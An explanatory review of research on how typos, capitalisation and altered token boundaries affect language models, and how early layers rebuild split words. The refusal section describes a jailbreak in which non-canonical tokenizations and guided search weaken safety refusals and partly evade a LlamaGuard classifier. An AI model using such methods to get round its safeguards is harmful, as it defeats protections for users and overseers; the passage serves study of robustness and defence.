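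Some typos can reduce accuracy much more than others. On school mathematics problems with one word in ten altered, Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy fell from 0.845 to 0.706 when they replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and to 0.569 when they swapped two letters. GPT-5.4, however, lost more accuracy from replacements than from swaps on average across four tests.

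The number of fragments doesn't explain these differences. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B text with mistakes typical of scanning software, such as confusing letters that look alike. These mistakes split words into more fragments than swapped letters did, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell only from 0.95 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 for swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fragments do less harm when the model has often seen them in training. With only 100 problems per condition, the smaller drop could be due to chance, but this is less likely for the larger one.

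Capitals can also lower accuracy. Accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points, on Llama 3.1 8B, when Dillitzer and colleagues wrote the correct answer in alternating capitals. Writing the answer entirely in capitals raised accuracy by up to 9 points, but this is weak evidence that capitals help a model understand, because the capitals made the correct answer stand out.

Capitals matter even when they don't split a word. Dillitzer and colleagues selected sentences in which changing the capitals didn't move the token boundaries, and the models still directed more attention to the altered words. The token IDs must have changed, although the paper says they didn't, because otherwise the model would have received identical input. Presumably the words kept the same boundaries but received different tokens, as "running" and "Running" do.

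Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with extended reasoning switched on than with it switched off. With reasoning on, its average accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.758 when one word in ten had a mistyped letter. Dillitzer and colleagues report that capitals barely affected two far less capable reasoning models, but both scored below 10% on normally written text, so they had little accuracy to lose.

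Tokenization may affect accuracy even without misspellings. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, models' accuracy differed significantly between the tenth of inputs that their tokenizers split worst and the tenth they split best. But badly split inputs probably contain rarer words and may be harder, so this comparison can't show that tokenization caused the difference. Testing that requires splitting the same text into different tokens.

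### Models without word fragments

Some models don't use BPE. A byte-level model such as Google's ByT5 has 259 tokens, one for each possible byte plus a few special ones. An unaccented English letter takes up one byte, so "garden" is always six tokens. In "gaRden" and "gareen", five of the six tokens match the correct spelling, and in "gadren" four do. An edit changes only the tokens for the letters it touches and can't move boundaries elsewhere in the word.

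The characters themselves are still wrong. A capital "R" has a different number from a lowercase one, scrambled letters are out of order, and a replaced letter is missing. The model also has to combine the letters into a word, but it has had more training at this because it does so for every word it receives.

To measure how much the tokenizer matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on easy questions with various kinds of errors. The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer lost 4% of its accuracy when the English questions contained spelling or grammar mistakes, compared with an average of 11% for all 14 models. On a broader set of English errors that included typos, missing spaces and scanning mistakes, it lost 14%, close to the average of 15%. On mistyped keys alone it lost 19%, more than the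 models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer (12%) or GPT-4o's (13%). The English questions were all variations on 40 originals, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that byte-level tokens solve the problem.

Tao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for CANINE, a model that processes single characters. They trained it and three models with ordinary tokenizers to judge how similar two sentences are. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its original score, while the others kept 49% to 55%. All four did about equally well when words were missing, which suggests that CANINE's advantage came from how it handles characters.

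A drawback of working with single characters is that the model has to process much longer sequences. ByT5's tokenizer uses 4.4 tokens for an average English word, while the other 13 tokenizers use between 1.1 and 1.8.

A tokenizer can instead keep whole words and treat their variants more consistently. TokenMonster, which has 32,000 tokens, limits how many ways capitals and spaces can change a word's tokens. The model that used it lost the least accuracy on average of the 14 in Altıntaş and colleagues' tests, 17% compared with an average of 24% across five languages. But it was also the least accurate on unaltered questions.

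Training can make a model less sensitive to character noise without changing the tokenizer. When Tao and colleagues further trained a group of ordinary language models on text with character noise, the average effect of such noise on their next-token probabilities fell from 0.30 to 0.17. The tokenizers still split misspelled words into the same fragments, but the models had become better at using them.

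## What happens when only the token boundaries change

A typo changes both the text of a request and its tokens, so experiments with typos can't show which change matters. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the text the same and splitting it into different tokens. For example, they can give Llama 3 the token numbers for peng/uin instead of the usual p/enguin. The spelling stays correct, so any consistent difference in the model's response comes from the new boundaries.

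Changing the token boundaries requires direct access to the model's input. Someone who can send only text can't choose the tokens, because the service's tokenizer splits the text. As Geh and colleagues point out, a service can block the technique by accepting only text, but this doesn't protect models that people download and run themselves. These experiments are therefore more useful as evidence about how refusal works than as a guide to ordinary use.

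### Counting and comparing tokenizations

A six-letter word has five gaps between its letters, and each gap can be a boundary or not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide it. A division is valid only if every piece is in the vocabulary. With the five merge rules in the earlier example, "garden" has 10 valid tokenizations. It can stay whole, or it can combine one of three beginnings (gar, ga/r or g/a/r) with one of three endings (den, d/en or d/e/n).

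The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, because the choices for different words multiply. Ten words with 10 tokenizations each have ten billion combinations. Researchers can't test them all, so they take samples at different distances from the canonical tokenization.

Geh and colleagues define this distance as the smallest number of token insertions needed to turn the canonical sequence into the other one. Deletions don't count, which lets a program sample evenly from all the tokenizations at a given distance. Turning "garden" into gar/den means deleting one token and inserting two, so the distance is 2.

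| Distance | Tokenizations of "garden" |
|---|---|
| 0 | garden |
| 2 | gar/den |
| 3 | ga/r/den, gar/d/en |
| 4 | g/a/r/den, ga/r/d/en, gar/d/e/n |
| 5 | g/a/r/d/en, ga/r/d/e/n |
| 6 | g/a/r/d/e/n |

The distance cannot exceed the number of characters. Most tokenizations lie near the middle of the range, so one picked at random from all of them is usually far from canonical. An appendix to the paper also gives a formula that counts only the added boundaries, which would put gar/den at distance 1.

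### How much understanding survives

Geh and colleagues first tested whether models still understand text with unusual token boundaries. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as how many eggs are in a carton of a dozen, and sampled 128 tokenizations at each distance from the standard tokenization. They counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than any of the three wrong ones. They tested Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion).

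Accuracy fell smoothly as tokenizations got further from the canonical one, and those close to it lowered accuracy only slightly. The trend is fairly reliable for these questions because there were many samples, but 15 questions are too few to show how much accuracy models lose in general.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 20 benchmarks, including exams, trivia and mathematics. They tried randomly splitting the canonical tokens into smaller ones, and also splitting the text into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each instruction-tuned model kept on average.

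| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These are high figures for models trained only on canonical tokenizations. One reason is that models can rebuild whole words internally from single characters, as *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows. But the ability varies widely between models. On an easy science exam, random tokenization lowered Qwen's score by 2.2 percentage points and OLMo's by 37.

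Changing the token boundaries can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100/000/0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as in 1/000/000, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Newer models still lose some accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested random tokenizations in 27 languages. Scores fell by an average of 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B, 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 23.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. English scores were comparatively stable, so these averages probably overstate the effect on English requests.

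Splitting tokens also makes the input longer, which could itself lower accuracy. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one of their tests using only tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the accuracy loss remained, so the position of the boundaries matters as well as their number.

### How refusal changes

Geh and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with a harmful request. They sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance and generated 32 replies to each tokenization, which gave 512 replies per distance. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 with Souly and colleagues' method.

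The canonical tokenization tended to get the lowest scores, and scores rose as the tokenizations moved away from it. For Llama 3, they later fell again. Because refusals score zero, the average score is the share of replies that aren't refusals multiplied by the average quality of those replies. For example, if half the replies at a moderate distance aren't refusals and those replies average 0.6, the overall score is 0.30. If 80% aren't refusals at a greater distance but those replies average 0.2, the overall score drops to 0.16. Llama 3's scores could therefore have fallen because the model understood less and less of the request, even as refusals kept getting rarer.

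OLMo 2's scores seemed to keep rising, and Geh and colleagues suggest that this model retains the meaning more reliably. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark results give some reason for doubt, since OLMo 2 7B lost the most accuracy of the three models they tested. But their Llama model was eight times the size of the one in the refusal experiment, so the two comparisons may not conflict.

A more serious limitation is that these curves come from a single request. Hundreds of replies at each distance make the result more precise for that request, but other requests could behave differently.

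Geh and colleagues also found that a guided search is more efficient than random choice at finding tokenizations that get past refusal. The search raised average scores on all three models across three sets of harmful requests, 665 requests in total. On AdvBench, for example, Llama 3's average rose from 0.023 to 0.275. So new boundaries alone can weaken refusal on many requests, but these results don't show how often random boundaries do so.

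In an older experiment, splitting harmful prompts at random token boundaries had small, mixed effects. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested whether splitting tokens at random could disrupt attacks that add a string of odd characters to a request. As a control, it also split requests without such a string, by skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges. The success rate rose from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco, but fell from 78% to 73% on Falcon. Only Vicuna initially refused nearly all the requests, so it gives the clearest test of whether new boundaries weaken refusal.

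### Whether safety training depends on the usual tokens

Geh and colleagues think safety training moves probability away from harmful answers mainly for canonical tokenizations and others close to them. Models first train on enormous amounts of text, from which they learn what words mean even when they are split into tokens in many different ways. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, so models may not learn to refuse across as many of those splits. A model could then understand a request with unusual token boundaries without having learned to refuse it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* had already proposed a similar idea and suggested training models to refuse randomly split requests.

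If this explanation is right, such training should make refusal hold up under new token boundaries. In the closest available test, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about the letters in words. After training on canonical tokenizations alone, the model scored 94% on canonical questions, about 64% on randomly tokenized ones and 6.1% when a search chose the worst tokenization it could find. Training on varied tokenizations removed nearly all of the loss from random tokenization, and the best version still scored 69.6% against the search.

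So a skill learned from a small set of canonically tokenized examples can depend heavily on the usual token boundaries. But questions about letters may be especially sensitive to how a word is divided, and the experiment didn't involve refusal.

Other behaviors learned late in training carry over to noncanonical tokenizations much better than refusal does. Before instruction tuning, models given a prompt split into single-character tokens tend to produce garbled text. Zheng and colleagues found that this largely stops once a model has trained on example instructions and responses, even though those examples use canonical tokenizations. Instruction tuning also uses little data compared with pretraining, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain why refusal would carry over less well.

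Safety training can also carry over to non-canonical tokenizations. Geh and colleagues gave the tokenizations from their search to LlamaGuard, a language model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. It flagged 84% of the AdvBench requests as unsafe, compared with 97% when they were tokenized canonically. The search targeted Llama 3, so LlamaGuard might miss more requests under other tokenizations.

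A simpler explanation for the refusal curves is that new token boundaries may just make the model's replies more erratic. The canonical request scored close to zero, so the average had almost no room to fall. More erratic replies would tend to raise the average even if safety training had no special connection to the canonical tokenization. Testing harmless requests could help separate these explanations. If new boundaries weaken refusal in particular, needless refusals should become rarer. If they only make replies more erratic, the model should start refusing some harmless requests it normally answers.

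Models may also react to unusual token boundaries as if they were spelling mistakes. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a misspelled word and the correct word with unusual boundaries, and asked which one contained the misspelling. The instruction-tuned model chose correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it could repeat words with unusual boundaries correctly 92% of the time. If refusal is weaker for text that looks misspelled, unusual boundaries could have the same effect as typos, even if distance from the canonical tokenization doesn't matter in itself.

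### Comparing new boundaries with real typos

When a misspelled request is sent as text, the tokenizer still splits it canonically, so "gaRden" in the earlier example becomes ga/R/den. Training data will have included some misspellings like this, but would almost never have included "penguin" split as peng/uin. To account for Best-of-N, Geh and colleagues' explanation would have to be broadened to the claim that safety training mainly covers the tokens of normally written requests.

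In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) directly compared typos with changes to token boundaries, though on programming problems instead of harmful requests. They followed OLMo 2 7B through its training and measured how far each change moved the vector at the prompt's last token. For both, the average shift shrank during training, except in the final layer, where it grew. The model had therefore learned to treat the altered prompts more like the originals, but some differences remained.

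Jain and colleagues then counted how many problems the instruction-tuned model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. With a new tokenization each time, the model solved more problems as the attempts increased, even though it always chose its most likely next token. It solved even more with new typos each time. They conclude that much of the variety typos produce comes from the changed text, because otherwise new token boundaries alone should have worked about as well.

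That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the two changes may not have been equally strong. The prompts with new boundaries contained more tokens than the misspelled ones, so they may have been harder for the model to understand.

Repeating the original prompt with random token sampling solved the most problems. Hughes and colleagues found the reverse for harmful requests, where misspelling did much better than repetition. Damaging a prompt usually makes a programming problem harder to solve, but it can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request if the damage weakens refusal more than understanding.

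## How early layers rebuild words from fragments

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n/ort/he/astern. None of these four tokens means "north" or "east", so the model has to recognise the combination rather than add up the meanings of the parts. This process, called detokenization, happens mainly at a word's last token, here "astern", because that is the first position with access to all the pieces.

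If detokenization works, a request that reaches the model in fragments can regain its full meaning within a few layers. Most of the evidence comes from correctly spelled words that a tokenizer or a researcher has split. These experiments don't test real typos, which have wrong or missing letters.

### Signs of a detokenization stage

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "detokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units*. They redesigned the MLPs in a set of Anthropic models to make individual neurons, the single numbers inside an MLP, easier to interpret, then read the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. In the early layers, many neurons responded to words or phrases made of several tokens. One responded to "ing" when it completed "Trend/ing". Some neurons in the late layers did the reverse and helped convert words back into tokens, for example by making "rag" more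 likely after "st" in "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues call these observations very preliminary. Looking only at the strongest responses can also mislead, because a neuron may respond more weakly to many other things.

A model has far fewer neurons than there are words and phrases, so it can't give each one its own neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, get around this limit. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. Single neurons in the early layers responded to many unrelated phrases, but a combination of neurons could pick out one phrase, such as "social security". Suppose one neuron responds to "social security" and fifty other phrases, and another responds to "social security" and fifty different ones. When both are active, the phrase is almost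 certainly "social security".

Once a model has represented a whole word, it may discard the fragments. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at a position, and the tokens around it, from the residual stream at each layer. At the last token of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy on that token and the ones before it fell quickly across layers. The same happened at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

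This evidence is indirect, because a probe's failure to find the fragments doesn't show that the whole word has replaced them. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the effect to list the words a model knows. For Llama 2 7B, their method extracted about 1,800 token sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of these were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, so the effect, though clear on average, doesn't reliably identify individual words.

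Other evidence comes from disturbing whole layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, but deleting the first layer ruined the models' predictions. The revised paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reports the most damage from changes to the early and final layers. Lad and colleagues also found that attention in the early layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens. They propose that models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization.

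The deletions are weak evidence for that first stage, because removing the first layer would disrupt whatever the later layers do. The attention pattern fits detokenization better, but models also use nearby words for other purposes, such as grammar.

### Finding the whole word at its last token

To look for the rebuilt words, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested in *From Tokens to Words* whether Llama 2 7B represents real words differently from meaningless ones. They made the meaningless words by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words, while keeping tokens that typically begin or end words in those positions. A simple classifier then labelled each vector as a word or a nonword based on the most similar vectors in its training data. Its accuracy was barely above chance in the first layers but reached 89% by layer 13.

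A classifier could do this just by detecting which tokens often occur together. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on the second-to-last token of longer words, which also appears in a familiar sequence but doesn't complete the word. Accuracy reached only 61%, so most of the difference depends on having reached the end of a word.

They then took words that are normally one token, such as "cats", and split them at random, for example into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last fragment with every input embedding in the vocabulary. If the closest embedding was the one for "cats", the model had built a representation very like the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, this happened for more than 80% of words at layer 15 and for 93.2% in at least one layer.

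Words that the tokenizer always splits need a different test, because they have no embedding of their own. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at such a word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote the complete word in 64% of cases, although the new prompt contained none of the word's tokens. For 77.4% of words, the vector from at least one layer worked. The model may not combine the tokens of the remaining words into a single vector, or may combine them in a form that it can't read back as input.

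To find out how the word gets there, they split words such as "eating" into eat/ing and identified the MLP outputs that most resembled the complete word, which came from about 5% of the layers. Deleting those outputs cut the share of words they could find at the last token from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

The method partly guarantees that result, because removing the outputs that resemble a word makes the word harder to find. Kaplan and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem, in which they split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 95% when the names were intact. Deleting random MLP outputs lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, while deleting the ones that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model evidently relied on the rebuilt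 name to answer.

### How attention finds the right fragments

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how strongly the last token of a two-token word attends to the token before it. In layers 1 and 2 of Llama 2 7B (counting from zero), it attended more strongly than a single-token word does to the word before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less strongly. The model seems to collect information from the earlier fragment quickly and then largely stop attending to it.

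Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that part of this behavior is visible in a model's weights, without running it on any text. They studied the smallest GPT-2 model, in which the first layer's attention consists of 12 heads, parallel units with separate weights. GPT-2 starts each position with the sum of a token embedding, e, and a position embedding, p. Ignoring some scaling and terms that depend only on the earlier position, a head scores the connection from position i to an earlier position j as

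(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ

where W holds the head's learned weights. The term eᵢWeⱼ depends only on the two tokens, wherever they appear. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for "iens" paired with each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" and "Al" scored highest, which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens".

Head 7 also tended to give higher scores to token pairs that are common in web text. Kamoda and colleagues measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, and head 7 averaged 0.88. The terms that depend on position give higher scores to nearby tokens. Together, these effects direct attention towards nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

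This explains how the first layer can find the fragments, but not how the model turns them into a word. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't explain how the model avoids joining tokens that are already complete words.

### Measuring whether a split word was rebuilt

Busigin and Pinter tried to separate what attention does from what the MLP does. They took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer normally keeps whole and gave the model each word once as a single token and once as two fragments, with no surrounding sentence. If the model reconstructs the word successfully, the vector at the last fragment should be almost the same as the vector at the intact word.

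Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between those two vectors near the end of the model:

canonicity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the vector for the split word and b is the vector for the intact one. The value is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Busigin and Pinter take both vectors after layer 30, the second-to-last of 32 layers numbered from zero, because the final layer reshapes the vectors to predict the next token.

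The model tends to behave more normally when a split has high canonicity. Its top next-token prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

The word "advanced" shows how much the choice of split matters. After ad/vanced, the model's predictions are close to those for the intact word and include "technology". After advance/d, they include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word, "draft" or "diet". People would probably find advance/d much easier to understand. The model probably does better with ad/vanced because "vanced" hardly occurs outside "advanced", whereas "d" could belong to many words.

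Other words follow the same pattern. Canonicity was 0.92 for med/ian but 0.26 for media/n, and 0.96 for sh/own but 0.29 for show/n. A split can therefore leave a meaningful word intact and still prevent the model from recognising the longer word that contains it.

### Attention carries a signal and the MLP combines it

Busigin and Pinter then compared pairs of split words that share one token. In each pair, the model rebuilt one word much better than the other.

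Some split words, such as po/or and err/or, end in the same token. The model rebuilds "poor" well, with a canonicity of 0.91, but "error" badly, at 0.48. The embedding of "or" is the same in both words, so any later difference at that position must come from the earlier token through attention.

To find where this happens, the researchers used activation patching to copy layer 1's attention output at "or" from the po/or run into the err/or run. Across 6,409 such pairs, the average similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs. Patching this output closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer.

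Other pairs share their first token, such as fo/lder (canonicity 0.94) and fo/od (0.51). Attention carries nearly the same information from "fo" in both runs, so copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying that layer's MLP output closed 53%.

Busigin and Pinter found that attention outputs were very similar within these pairs, even though the last token can affect which tokens a head attends to. Their average cosine similarity was 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. Swapping the outputs had almost no effect, so they can't explain why the model rebuilds "folder" and not "food".

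The evidence is slightly stronger for attention than for the MLP, because an MLP's output also reflects the last token by itself. The second patch may therefore have copied some information about "lder" that didn't depend on "fo". But the attention output doesn't yet contain the finished word, since the three most important heads write vectors whose average cosine similarity to the intact word's embedding is only 0.053. Something has to combine this weak signal with the last fragment, and the MLP is the next component to receive both. When Busigin and Pinter deleted layer 1's MLP output from successful runs, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Deleting layer 0's MLP output had a similar effect, while deleting the output of any MLP after layer 3 made little difference.

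On this account, layer 1's attention brings a small signal about "ad" to the position of "vanced", and the MLP combines the two into a representation close to that of "advanced". When the word is split into "advance" and "d" instead, the combination fails, and later layers continue from a "d" that seems to begin another word.

A control experiment supports this account. Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on pairs of ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no word to rebuild. On a measure suited to both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words. So layer 1's attention also carries information between separate words, but its effect is about eight times as large when the tokens form one word.

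The patches also changed what the model predicted. For pairs with the same last token, the attention patch raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. Successful splits agreed 60.4% of the time, so copying one vector from one layer restored much, but not all, of the normal behavior.

### Longer words and other models

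Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire vector at the last token from a successful run into a failed one, one layer at a time, and noted the first layer where this closed at least 80% of the gap between the two runs. In Llama 2 7B, this was layer 2 for words in two pieces and layer 6 for words in six. The third piece added about three layers, and each piece after that added less than one.

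The tokens in the middle of a word help pass information along. For example, ant/ic/ipa/tion and part/ic/ipa/tion differ only in their first piece. Attention at "tion" can draw on "ant" directly, but "ic" and "ipa" also carry information about it by then. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with ones from a failed run, canonicity fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. Replacing one position at a time did less damage than these totals would suggest, because the other positions partly compensated.

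In all twelve models in the study, attention carried information and the MLPs combined it. The number of layers this took varied with how each model encodes word order. GPT-2 and other older models learn a separate vector for each position in the text. Llama 2 and most of the newer models use rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two tokens into their attention score. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the score as the distance grows. The table gives the layer at which a patch first closed 80% of the gap.

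| Position method | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The models didn't divide this way by size, number of layers or training data. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding makes it easy for a head to pick out the immediately preceding token, so a single layer can do most of the rebuilding. They haven't tested this explanation. With only twelve models, some other difference between the older and newer designs could be responsible.

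The results also help interpret Kamoda and colleagues' findings about GPT-2. Copying the whole vector after layer 1 closed 2.3% of the gap in the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, compared with 60.5% in Llama 2 7B. Unless the smallest GPT-2 works very differently, its first layer probably only begins to gather the fragments.

### Combining fragments or looking words up

Researchers disagree about what the MLPs do with the fragments. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words in its MLP weights that includes words outside the tokenizer's vocabulary. In their account, attention gathers the fragments, and the MLPs then retrieve the matching word. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLPs instead transform the fragments continuously, without looking up a separate entry for each word.

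Busigin and Pinter's main evidence comes from multiplying layer 1's MLP output by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, then declined. The word didn't suddenly appear at any threshold, so they conclude that the MLP doesn't retrieve words from a table.

This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Even if the MLP did look up a stored vector for "advanced" and add it to the residual stream, adding half of that vector would move the total part of the way towards "advanced", so canonicity would still change smoothly. A better test would be to change the MLP's input gradually, for example by blending the signals from two different first tokens, and see whether the output switches abruptly from one word to another.

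Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because the model may build a word from several stored vectors and retrieve it in more than one layer, which makes it less like a dictionary than the name suggests. An MLP that adds up many partial matches could fit either description.

The two papers place the word's appearance at different layers because they measure different things. Busigin and Pinter find that by layer 2, the last position of a two-piece word in Llama 2 7B holds most of the information that later layers need to finish rebuilding it. Kaplan and colleagues measure when the vector is closest to the word's own input embedding, which happens most often around layer 15. The early layers can therefore identify the word well before the vector resembles its embedding.

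The model can use the rebuilt words as if they were tokens, whether or not it has a lexicon. Kaplan and colleagues turned the vectors for multi-token words into new vocabulary entries for Llama 2 7B, without changing the model's existing weights. On English Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. Across three collections of text, the new entries shortened the input by 10.5% to 14.5%.

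### Predicting failures from the early layers

Rebuilding happens so early that Busigin and Pinter could predict its outcome long before the model's final layer. They averaged the early-layer vectors for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and did the same for the fifth with the lowest. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the residual stream, and a new split word's position along it indicates how likely the model is to rebuild the word.

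In Llama 2 7B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 2 when words appeared alone, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. A probe trained on words inside Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. When the researchers trained the probe on isolated words and tested it on different words in sentences, it still reached 0.91.

Across all twelve models, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. These figures overstate how well the probe would perform on an average word, because the researchers left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart.

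Canonicity is also a limited definition of success, because it would count a split word as a partial failure if the model represented it differently from the intact word but still used it correctly. It also requires a single-token version for comparison, so unlike Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, it can't cover the rare words and technical terms that tokenizers always split.

### Words spelled out letter by letter

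Yang and colleagues studied a more extreme case, in which every character is its own token. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they compared the vector at every character with the model's input embeddings and listed the five closest tokens. Their recovery score is the share of the text's normal tokens that appear anywhere in those lists:

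recovery = normal tokens found in the lists / all different normal tokens in the text

If a question normally contains 20 different tokens and 14 of them appear, the score is 70%. A token could appear in the list for an unrelated part of the text, so Yang and colleagues also counted tokens only when they appeared at their own letters. The scores fell slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. The pattern was also similar when they split words into random fragments instead of single characters.

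To test whether the models use the recovered words, they tried removing them. For each normal token, they took the direction w that the model uses to predict that token as output. They then subtracted that direction from the vector h at each of the token's letters:

new h = h − (h · w) w

If w has length 1, this removes the part of h that points along w and leaves the rest unchanged. Starting the removal in the early layers greatly reduced the models' accuracy, while starting it later had little effect. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy. The model recovered many more tokens in later layers, but removing those had little effect, presumably because it had already used the words to interpret the question.

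The experiment would be more convincing with a control that removed unrelated directions, like the random deletions in Kaplan and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues also used the input embeddings to detect words but the output embeddings to remove them. Qwen 2.5 7B has separate input and output embeddings, so in that model they may not have removed exactly what they detected.

They also blocked attention between letters of the same token, leaving all other attention in place. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery score in all three models. Blocking it from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy much more than blocking it from a later one. This fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that early attention brings the pieces of a word together.

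One example suggests that the damage is specific to the word. When a model received "What is the capital of France?" one character at a time, it gave "Paris" a probability above 99.9%. Yang and colleagues then blocked attention only between the letters of "France", and the probability of "Paris" fell to 18%, with Rome at 17% and Berlin at 12%. The model still processed the question as one about a capital city but mostly failed to identify the country.

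### Does word recovery explain robustness?

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can handle text split into characters because they recover the original words. In their results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, models that recover more words don't consistently lose less accuracy, though we might expect them to if this conclusion is right.

| Model | Highest recovery score | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters |
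|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | −2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | −35.8 points |

Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost about 15 times as many points. Timing may explain part of this. The table gives each model's best layer, and much of Llama's recovery comes in the middle and late layers, which may be too late to help. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that early recovery is what matters.

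Within the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy. On ARC-Easy, accuracy fell by 24.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 6.7 for the 3-billion version and 2.3 for the 7-billion version. The larger of two Gemma models also lost far less accuracy than the smaller one. But larger models are better at many things, so this doesn't show that early recovery caused the smaller losses.

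Qwen's low score may also be due more to the measure than to the model. The recovery score counts a word only if some vector comes close to its input embedding, and Qwen could represent the word in another form. Qwen scored 39% on tokens with five or more characters, compared with 86% on those with two. Yet it answered 93% of the questions correctly, which would be very unlikely if it had failed to recognise most of the longer words.

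Mistral 7B is harder to explain. Its word recovery was broadly similar to Qwen 2.5 7B's, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about chance for four-option questions. Rebuilding words may be necessary for understanding fragmented text, but it isn't enough if later layers can't use the rebuilt words.

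## How well word rebuilding survives misspelling

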